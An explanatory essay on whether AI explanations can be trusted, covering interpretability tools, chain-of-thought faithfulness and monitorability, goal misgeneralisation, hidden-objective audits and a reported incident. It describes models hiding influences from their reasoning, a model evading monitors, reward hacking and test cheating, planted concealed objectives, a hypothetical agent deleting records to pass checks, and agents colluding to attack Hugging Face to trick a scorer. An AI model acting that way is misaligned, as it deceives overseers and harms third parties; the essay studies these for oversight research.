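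When researchers don't find a mechanism inside a model, they often can't tell whether it is absent or their tools missed it. Before the model Haiku wrote the second line of one rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active, and suppressing them led it to end the line with "habit" instead. The researchers found planned rhymes like this in about half the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned its rhyme, or the transcoder used to identify features may have lacked one for the planned word.

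The intervention tests also have weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues usually intervened on whole groups of features, tried several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes a graph easier to confirm. They also compared the substitute model with the real one more systematically. One layer after an intervention, both had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

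Lindsey and colleagues think the method could eventually help with safety audits, but they warn against exaggerating what it can do now. They consider how it might contribute to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If they inspected a model and found no problem, they would count this as only very modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance they would have missed a problem.

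### Two circuits for one network

A circuit can pass every test of its output and still not be the only correct explanation. Consider a tiny network that checks the migration of customer accounts by flagging any account that exists in only one of the two billing systems. Let a be 1 if the account is in the old system and 0 if not, and let b be the same for the new system. The network has four neurons, and [ ]₊ means that a negative result becomes zero:

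n₁ = [a − b]₊  n₂ = [b − a]₊  n₃ = [a + b]₊  n₄ = [a + b − 1]₊

Its output is ½(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2n₄), and it flags the account if the output is above ¼.

| The account exists in | n₁ + n₂ | n₃ − 2n₄ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The old system only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The new system only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who wants the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's decisions might delete n₃ and n₄. The output for a flagged account falls to ½, which is still above the threshold, so every decision stays the same. She concludes that the network detects accounts that are in one system and missing from the other. Her colleague deletes n₁ and n₂ instead, also without changing any decision, and concludes that the network detects accounts that are in at least one system and then excludes those in both.

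The two circuits share no neurons and carry out different calculations, yet each matches the network on every possible input. Each researcher has correctly described half of the network and would be wrong only if they claimed to have found the whole mechanism.

Deleting a circuit can also be misleading. Removing n₁ and n₂ never changes a decision, so someone might conclude that these neurons do nothing, even though they supply half of the output for every flagged account. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that real models often have several mechanisms working in parallel, so one can matter without being strictly necessary.

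Writing out the whole calculation of a four-neuron network reveals both circuits, but nobody can do this for a large language model. A company that had to explain such a model could present whichever circuit sounded more acceptable, and a regulator who tested only whether that circuit reproduced the model's decisions would have no grounds to object.

Better imitation wouldn't fully solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could reproduce the model's activations perfectly on the transcoder's training texts and still compute them differently. Its outputs might then differ from the model's activations on unfamiliar texts, where predictions about the model's behaviour would be most valuable.

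### Concepts a model could put into words

More recent work looks for one kind of internal representation instead of trying to map a whole computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. Most of the paper's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

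The lens is based on the matrix

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and h(final) for those at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, both at the same word and at later ones. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts, so that it reflects the model's general tendency to say a word and not what happens in one context. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual conversion to word scores produces a ranked list of words.

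In one experiment, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. In another, they asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered. When they replaced the internal representation of soccer with that of rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

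They then divided the model's representations of various concepts into a part they could build from a few J-lens words and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical representation. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials. So a small part of the representation largely determines what the model can report.

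Other behaviour can depend on information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. The model used this information to supply one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when they asked the model to name the part of speech.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that the researchers invited, Dehaene and Naccache describe an intervention that produced an even clearer split. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said that the passage was in French, but it continued the passage in Spanish.

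The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Because there are more J-lens words than dimensions in the activations, the same activations can be broken down into words in many ways. The researchers get a usable answer by allowing only a few words at once, usually no more than 25. This limit is reasonable, but choosing it affects the answer, as a similar choice did for the sparse autoencoder that selected "duplicate" over "invoice" and "refund".

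Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports in the same collection that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. This makes it unlikely that the results are specific to Claude. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses during an audit, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He says that basically no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything important.

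### Whether the findings are useful

Interpretability researchers have begun to ask why their work has had so little practical effect. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. Reviewers for a 2025 workshop on this subject marked 21.8% of the submitted papers as not actionable enough.

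Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often outperformed interpretability methods at steering a language model's behaviour. This result is a good reason not to choose those methods for steering, but a weaker reason to doubt their value as evidence, because a developer can stop an agent from deleting records by instructing it not to and still not know why it deleted them.

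But practical results can also be evidence about an explanation. If a fix based on an explanation works better than the alternatives, the explanation is less likely to be an artefact of the method. Orgad and colleagues point to some such successes, including techniques for editing particular facts or behaviours in a model without retraining it. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude.

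Most of these methods also require a model's weights and activations, which the developers of the most powerful models often keep private. In that case, both the company that uses the agent and any regulator would have to get access to the model to inspect it themselves, or else rely on the developer's own findings.

### What an inspector could claim about the deletion

Suppose the developer examines the language model's internals at the point where it wrote the command to delete the 300 records, and finds an active feature that seems to mean "duplicate". The evidence for a modest claim about that feature differs greatly from the evidence for a sweeping claim about the whole model.

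| Claim | Evidence needed | Strength of support with current methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model represented the records as duplicates | The feature is active here, and its label also fits other texts that activate it | Often good when a method finds the concept, although labels can be wrong |
| This representation influenced the command | Suppressing or replacing the feature changes the command as predicted | Good for the case tested, as with Texas and California. If nothing changes, the feature may still matter, because a parallel path can produce the same output |
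| This is the whole mechanism | The circuit accounts for the entire computation, and no other part of the model contributes | Poor. Lindsey and colleagues describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms even in their successful cases |
| Nothing else is there, such as a representation of the automatic check that the old records were causing to fail | A search with a method that would reliably have found it | Very poor. Nanda, in Dehaene and colleagues, knows of almost no technique that reliably flags everything important |

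## A model's own account of its reasoning

The employee who wants to know why the agent deleted 300 records could ask it. A language model will explain almost any output in fluent English within seconds, so asking it is the easiest way to meet an explanation requirement. Many researchers already treat such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, the text a language model writes as its reasoning before it answers. It estimates that 244 of them, including 38% of those on medical AI, treated this text as a way to make the model interpretable.

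### Text written before and after the answer

If the employee asks on Thursday about Wednesday's deletion, the model's reply cannot have caused the deletion. The reply is faithful only if the model has some access to whatever led to the delete command and bases the reply on that rather than on what usually explains such commands. A reply can convince a reader without meeting either condition, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 did.

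A language model writes its chain of thought, the text of its reasoning, before the command. It chooses each word fragment after processing everything written so far, so the chain of thought is one of the inputs to the command and can be part of its cause. A chain of thought is faithful if the command depends on it and the text includes everything else that changed the command.

Suppose the agent wrote "these records match current accounts, so they are duplicates" and then deleted them. A tester could change the sentence to say that the records don't match, and let the agent continue. If it still deletes them, the deletion didn't depend on the sentence. Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect of these changes on the models' answers varied substantially from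 task to task. It is harder to test whether the text left something out, because the tester has to guess what is missing, such as the fact that the old records were making the automatic check fail.

### Reasons for a decision already made

A bank might also use a language model to explain decisions that another system made. It could supply the woman's file and the network's refusal, and ask for a letter. The language model had no part in the refusal, so unless the bank also specified which facts had affected the decision, the reasons in the letter would only be guesses.

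*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) studied text of this kind by giving five models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Veldanda also asked the models to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario, and they responded every time apart from four technical errors. If a model will justify either decision in the same case, its explanation gives the bank no evidence about why the network refused.

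The study mainly tested whether the justifications differ across demographic groups. Each scenario had two versions that were identical except for the person's name or another sign of their group. Explanations about women were on average 17 words longer than those about men and contained about one more distinct reason. Explanations about Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer reasons than those about Christians. Veldanda found no significant differences by race or age after accounting for which group got more.

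The paper makes the stronger claim that explanations differed significantly on all eight of its measures. But that test measured the size of each difference regardless of direction, and any two texts will usually differ by a few words. To show that the group mattered, Veldanda would have needed to compare these differences with those between explanations for two names from the same group. The evidence about direction is also limited. Four of 25 comparisons passed the 5% threshold, when one or two would be expected by chance, and the results on religion come from only eight scenarios.

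Some individual cases are more worrying than the averages. Qwen3 32B occasionally wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about another in the same situation. A person who receives the shorter explanation has less to contest. Telling the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally full explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

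### Whether models can report their internal states

Explanations that a model writes after the fact would be more useful if the model could report on its own workings. There is some evidence that models can do this, within limits. Young cites research by Kadavath and colleagues in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. But a model could make such predictions without being able to describe how it reaches its answers, just as a good speller may not know how she remembers the words.

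Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Swapping the model's internal representation of soccer for that of rugby changed the sport it named, so its report depended on its internal state. But swapping Spanish for French changed the language it reported without changing the language it wrote in, so a model's report and its behaviour can follow different representations. If the agent replies that the records were duplicates, it may be correctly reporting something the model represented, even if something else produced the delete command.

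### Hints missing from the reasoning

Researchers have mostly tested chains of thought by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues used worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, for instance, or attributed a suggested answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias this introduced, but their explanations didn't mention it. On questions about social stereotypes, the models often gave a stereotyped answer and justified it on other grounds.

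The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question produces the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone produces the answer. The bias changed the answer without appearing in the chain of thought, so it must have affected the answer some other way.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They asked the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, each with and without a hint. The hints included a user's remark that a certain option was probably right, an answer key in the question's metadata, and grading code that gave away the answer. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked its chain of thought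 for an acknowledgment that it had relied on the hint. They found one 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer. In another experiment, training made models use such hints more often, but the hints still appeared in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the main test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and, on average, acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of their chains of thought.

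| Model | Test | Chains of thought that acknowledged the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Young | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |

A model's size hardly predicted how often it acknowledged hints, and the type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those indicating that the model had chosen the same option before. A lender's files contain plenty of information similar to the second type. If a language model sees that the lender refused an applicant last year, it may refuse her again and mention only her debts in its explanation.

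The two results for DeepSeek-R1 are far apart. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the studies used different judges to read the chains of thought. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication by Redwood Research, suggests that the choice of judge strongly affects the result. When the older model Claude 3 Opus judged DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, it rated far fewer of them faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its result was close to Anthropic's.

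One of their disagreements concerns a question about a buyer who claims an oral price of $100,000 although the written contract says $110,000. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the law on written contracts and chose option B, which was correct. It then noted that the metadata also gave B, "so that confirms". This time Claude 3 Opus called the text faithful, and Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed because it thought the legal argument would have led to B anyway. But the test counted only questions on which DeepSeek-R1 had chosen a different option without the metadata hint. Nobody can tell from the text whether the hint changed its answer or it happened to get the question right on its second try.

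The replication covered 30 models, including several from 2026. All of them were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. Young's rates come only from wrong hints, so they probably overstate how often the models would acknowledge an influence that pointed in a reasonable direction.

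Anthropic had reported for several of its models that tests of this kind no longer worked because newer models rarely followed the hints. The replication found that every Claude model it tested still followed them, though less often than older ones did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but many of the newest commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out a mention of the hint. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the person who directed it was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

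Keeping only the final answer, without the chain of thought, loses even more. Young counted keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young's conclusion that models suppress the acknowledgement goes too far, since the prompt asked them only to choose an option, not to explain their choice. But a company that stored only the answers would still have lost most of the evidence.

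### Tasks too hard to do without writing

A model can follow a hint that names the answer without reasoning through the problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that harder tasks put more constraints on what a model writes in its chain of thought.

The argument depends on the design of the transformer, which nearly all frontier models use. For each word fragment, information moves through the layers only from first to last. A later layer can pass a result back to an earlier one only through the text, which the model processes again from the first layer. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can perform must therefore use the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this text by default, because models learned to write from human language. A model may also tend to write out its reasoning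 on easier tasks, though it doesn't need to.

*Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a test of this idea. METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using it. Most of the hint tests used hints that a model could follow without any reasoning, so METR's result is good evidence against dismissing chains of thought because of those tests.

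*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examined five models' correct answers to hard questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five, scored every chain of thought, including its own, for legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer). All five models scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. To check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own text, the researchers repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, another of the five, and got similar results.

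Neither score measures faithfulness, which Emmons and colleagues say nobody can measure directly. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would get the top score for coverage, since a reader can reach 95 from it. The researchers try to avoid such cases by using only tasks they consider too hard to do without a chain of thought. They therefore assume that the chain of thought was necessary, and their results can't confirm it.

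The argument from difficulty hardly applies to the refused loan. The bank's network computes a score from forty facts without producing any text, and a language model could probably refuse an applicant without much reasoning either. Most decisions that trigger explanation requirements are of this kind. Emmons and colleagues warn that on simple tasks, the chain of thought may be a rationalisation unconnected to the model's actual computation.

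It helps more with the agent, which could hardly plan a week's migration without writing things down. Its chain of thought probably shows how it matched old accounts to new ones. But deciding to delete records because they are blocking a check takes very little reasoning, so that reason for deleting them might never appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought may contain only the harmless part of a model's reasoning. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more of it internally.

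### What developers report about their 2026 models

A chain of thought is monitorable to the extent that a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since the text can omit much of the model's reasoning as long as it reveals signs of misbehaviour. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz read OpenAI's report on that model as showing monitorability mostly similar to that of earlier models.

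That changed with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, states that monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's full report calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, although OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

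OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These results are hard to interpret together. A model that misbehaves less has less misbehaviour to reveal in its chain of thought, but if the monitors relied on the chain of thought, a less revealing one would also lead to fewer flags. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, by an outside critic, argues that some of the apparent improvements may be warning signs. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

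The cause of the decrease is unclear. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that leaves less legible traces. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this. If the report is right, Astra may be able to do more successive reasoning steps internally, and the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning would apply to fewer tasks.

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers reward a model for reasoning text that looks good, the text may reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. Anthropic (2025) stated in its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it still did not train on the chain of thought. Avoiding such training removes one reason for the text to mislead, but it doesn't help with reasoning that a model never writes down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises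 this concern about Anthropic's assessment of a later model.

### Using a self-written explanation in a legal file

A chain of thought is most useful in a legal file when it is evidence against the system. If the agent's text on Wednesday reads, "The check fails because of these old records, so delete them," that would be a good reason to investigate, whatever the log records about duplicates. The company should therefore keep the full, unedited chain of thought with a record of the agent's actions. If the developer provides only a summary, the company should note that in the file. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists gaps in audit trails and rationalisation after the fact among the main failures of AI agents.

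A chain of thought that mentions nothing improper is much weaker evidence. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and a regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant's nationality changed the decision. Suppose also that the text would mention nationality in 25% of the cases where it mattered, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's test, and never when it didn't. If the text doesn't mention it, the chance becomes

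0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

With Young's average rate of 69.7%, it would fall to about 3.3%. The true rate for nationality in loan decisions could differ considerably from both, and the bank can only measure it by changing the nationality given for applicants and seeing which decisions change. That test would give the bank better evidence than the text does.

A language model can write the letter to the applicant if the reasons come from somewhere else. If a draft lists her high debts as a reason, the bank can rerun the decision with lower debts, several times if the output varies, and keep that reason only if the result changes. Without this kind of check, the bank would have little basis for claiming that the letter describes the procedure "actually applied", as the Court of Justice requires, or the factors the bank actually considered, as the American rules require.

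Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should show the chain of thought to users, because doing so could create pressure to train the text to "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational risks. A law that made the chain of thought the explanation sent to every refused applicant would add to that pressure. If developers instead gave the unedited text to an authority or court on request, as the CK ruling allows for trade secrets, fewer people would read it, but developers would still know that it could be used against them.

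## Explaining a decision and knowing an objective

Even a complete and honest chain of thought for Wednesday's deletion would explain only that deletion. The company also needs to know whether the agent is working to get the accounts right or to make the checks pass. Two test questions from the debate about requiring explanations of advanced AI show why this is harder to find out.

### A plant and a plan

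Suppose someone shows a system a photo of a leather oak, which rarely grows above ten feet, and asks whether it is a bush or a tree. The system answers "tree". A tester can find out why by changing the photo. She changes features people have words for, such as the plant's height, trunk thickness and leaf shape, because changing one pixel at a time would give her an enormous list of tiny effects. If the answer becomes "bush" when she makes the plant shorter but stays the same when she alters the leaves, then height mattered and leaf shape probably didn't. She can also check whether discussing Christmas trees with the system first changes its answer.

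Now she asks the system whether it plans to take over the world, and it answers "no". If it still answers "no" when she rewords the question or asks it in French, she has learned that the wording makes no difference. The system may have no such plan, but it may also answer "no" because it expects an attempt to fail, nobody has asked it to try, it has learned that taking over would be wrong, or admitting to a plan would be unwise. It would give the same answer to every version of the question in all of these cases, but would behave very differently across them if it ever got a real opportunity.

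To tell them apart, she would have to change something inside the system, such as its estimate of whether an attempt would succeed. A system that had held back only because it expected to fail might then answer differently. The swap of soccer for rugby showed that such changes are possible, but an estimate of success at something so complicated would be much harder to find. A developer could also wrongly claim to have found it. The result could also mislead, because a system with a reason to hide its plan would still answer "no" after its estimate went up. Raising the estimate in a capable system might even prompt it to make the attempt, although that would be better in a controlled test than later.

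The refused loan is like the question about the plant, because the bank can change the facts in the file to find out what mattered. The agent raises both kinds of question. The company can restore the old records, change them so they no longer match any current account, and see whether the agent still deletes them. That would help explain the deletion, but it might not show what the agent does when a check and the accounts conflict in some other way.

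### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues deliberately trained agents whose behaviour fitted two objectives. One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent with the coin in random places, it still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

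The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues an objective other than the one its training rewarded. During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. Under either objective, the explanation for each jump would also have been that a monster was in the way. This explanation could be perfectly faithful, and a tester could confirm it by removing the monster and seeing that the agent no longer jumped. But the explanation would not show her whether the agent's objective was to reach the coin or to go right.

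Watching more training levels wouldn't have helped either. The paper treats the objective as something an observer infers from a run τ using Bayes' rule, which gives

P(right | τ) / P(coin | τ) = [ P(τ | right) / P(τ | coin) ] × [ P(right) / P(coin) ]

On a training level, both objectives make the run equally likely, so the ratio in the first pair of brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same, even after a thousand runs. Suppose that on a level with the coin in the middle, an agent that goes right would run past the coin 80% of the time, and an agent that pursues the coin would do so 5% of the time. Each run past the coin then multiplies the odds in favour of "right" by 16.

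This works only for objectives the observer has thought of. Training levels also ended at a tall wall, so the agent might have been heading for that. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with a wall the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The researchers accept that other objectives might still explain its behaviour. They also accept that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, where it is hard to say how likely each objective was to begin with.

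Looking inside the agent would have misled an inspector. The agent was trained with an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates the reward still to come. The inspector might reasonably take the critic's estimates as a record of what the agent values. They were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them, which correctly suggests that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin. But the estimates were highest just before the wall, so the inspector would have expected the agent to stop there, and it went straight through. A feature attribution for the critic highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, which would have left the inspector unsure about both.

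Another of the paper's games is closer to the billing migration. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A developer who rewarded an agent only for correct accounts might end up with one that pursues passing checks, if the two nearly always went together in training.

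Goal misgeneralisation isn't inevitable. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with coins on the right pursued the coin in new levels without further information about rewards.

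Varying the coin's position works for developers who already know that position is the problem, but a company that buys an agent doesn't know which features occurred together in its training. The case for explanation requirements depends on the assumption that a faithful explanation of what a system did reveals what it will do elsewhere, and the CoinRun agent is a clear counterexample.

### Any behaviour fits any preference

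Moving the coin was informative because the researchers assumed the agent was competent. An agent that wanted the coin but was bad at getting it might also have run past it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without some assumption about competence, behaviour is compatible with every possible set of preferences. Their paper is about how a machine could infer what people want, but the basic theorem applies to anything that acts.

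They describe an agent's preferences as a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The pair (p, R) is a possible description of the agent if p(R) = π. Such a planner exists for any policy and any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

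That planner is artificial, but there is a less obvious way to get the wrong preferences. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose the agent can delete or keep a duplicate record. R assigns +1 to deleting and −1 to keeping, and p chooses the action with the higher number, so the agent deletes the record. −R assigns −1 to deleting and +1 to keeping, and −p chooses the action with the lower number, so the agent still deletes the record. The first pair describes a competent agent that wants duplicates gone, and the second describes an agent that wants to keep them but always acts against that goal. Both pairs predict the same action in every situation, so observing more of the agent's behaviour could not show which is correct.

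Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, and two minus signs add almost nothing to that length. Some of the simplest descriptions are useless, such as one that gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that a realistic account of a person's aims and biases would be more complicated than these. An observer who always chose the simplest description would therefore tend to be wrong about people's aims and biases.

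People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone, about what others are likely to want and how competently others pursue it.

The theorem is less of an obstacle for AI systems than it may seem. It assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. A company that knew what its agent would do in every situation could predict its actions without knowing its objective. In practice, the company has seen only a small sample of the agent's behaviour, so it has the CoinRun problem. It can also reasonably assume that an agent which completes long tasks isn't systematically doing the opposite of what it aims for.

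The theorem matters more when someone wants to use an inferred objective for a different system. If a developer has mistaken −R for R and builds a successor meant to have the same preferences but plan better, the better planning will make the results worse. A milder version of the problem arises after any accident. If the agent deletes a customer's only account, the company has to decide whether the deletion served the agent's objective or was a mistake, and its answer depends on how competent it assumes the agent is.

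### Searching for objectives that researchers planted

A hidden objective is one that a system has but does not disclose when asked. Researchers practise finding them in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have and conceal an objective, and people who don't know the objective try to discover it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue high scores from its training process rather than the good behaviour the scores were meant to reward. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

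One technique from that work has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold something in its replies may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or an attempt to make users emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on fictional documents that described it. They also used two methods to teach the models not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions.

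The investigator chats with a model, uses any additional tool it has, and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if at least one guess is right.

| Models and tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| All models, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| All models, best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest type of model, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest type of model, average across tools | 22.2% |

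The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents, while the hardest had learned it from conversations and then undergone training that penalised confessions. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. The best tool overall made the model continue many kinds of text outside the usual chat format, which requires no access to the model's internals.

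Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly reduced it on models whose training had penalised confessions. One of these tools, which steered models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed the false leads.

Inspection can still help in particular cases. One model was sceptical about proposals to regulate AI, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator succeeded in 8 attempts, because active features related to AI governance led it to ask about that subject. Another tool that reads activations reached 14, but two tools that only sampled more of the model's text reached 15.

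In another case, the investigator had good evidence but didn't know how to use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely produced the answers the tests checked for. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. An inspector who already suspected cheating would probably have seen the connection.

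The success rates are generous in that the investigator knew there was something to find and needed only one of its ten guesses to be right. A real auditor doesn't know whether a model has a hidden objective, and would have to decide which guess to believe. But the investigator was a relatively small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might do better.

Finding a hidden behaviour also may not reveal the model's objective. One of the 56 models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Its objective could be to please the company, to avoid retraining or to imitate its training examples, and these objectives could lead to different behaviour in other situations.

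### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to work out the motives of AI agents in a real incident, where nobody had planted a motive for them to find. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

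Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they considered two motives that could explain the same break-in. The agents might have wanted solutions to their tasks, or they might have wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored them so that they could trick it. The report concludes that tricking the scorer seemed to be the more important motive.

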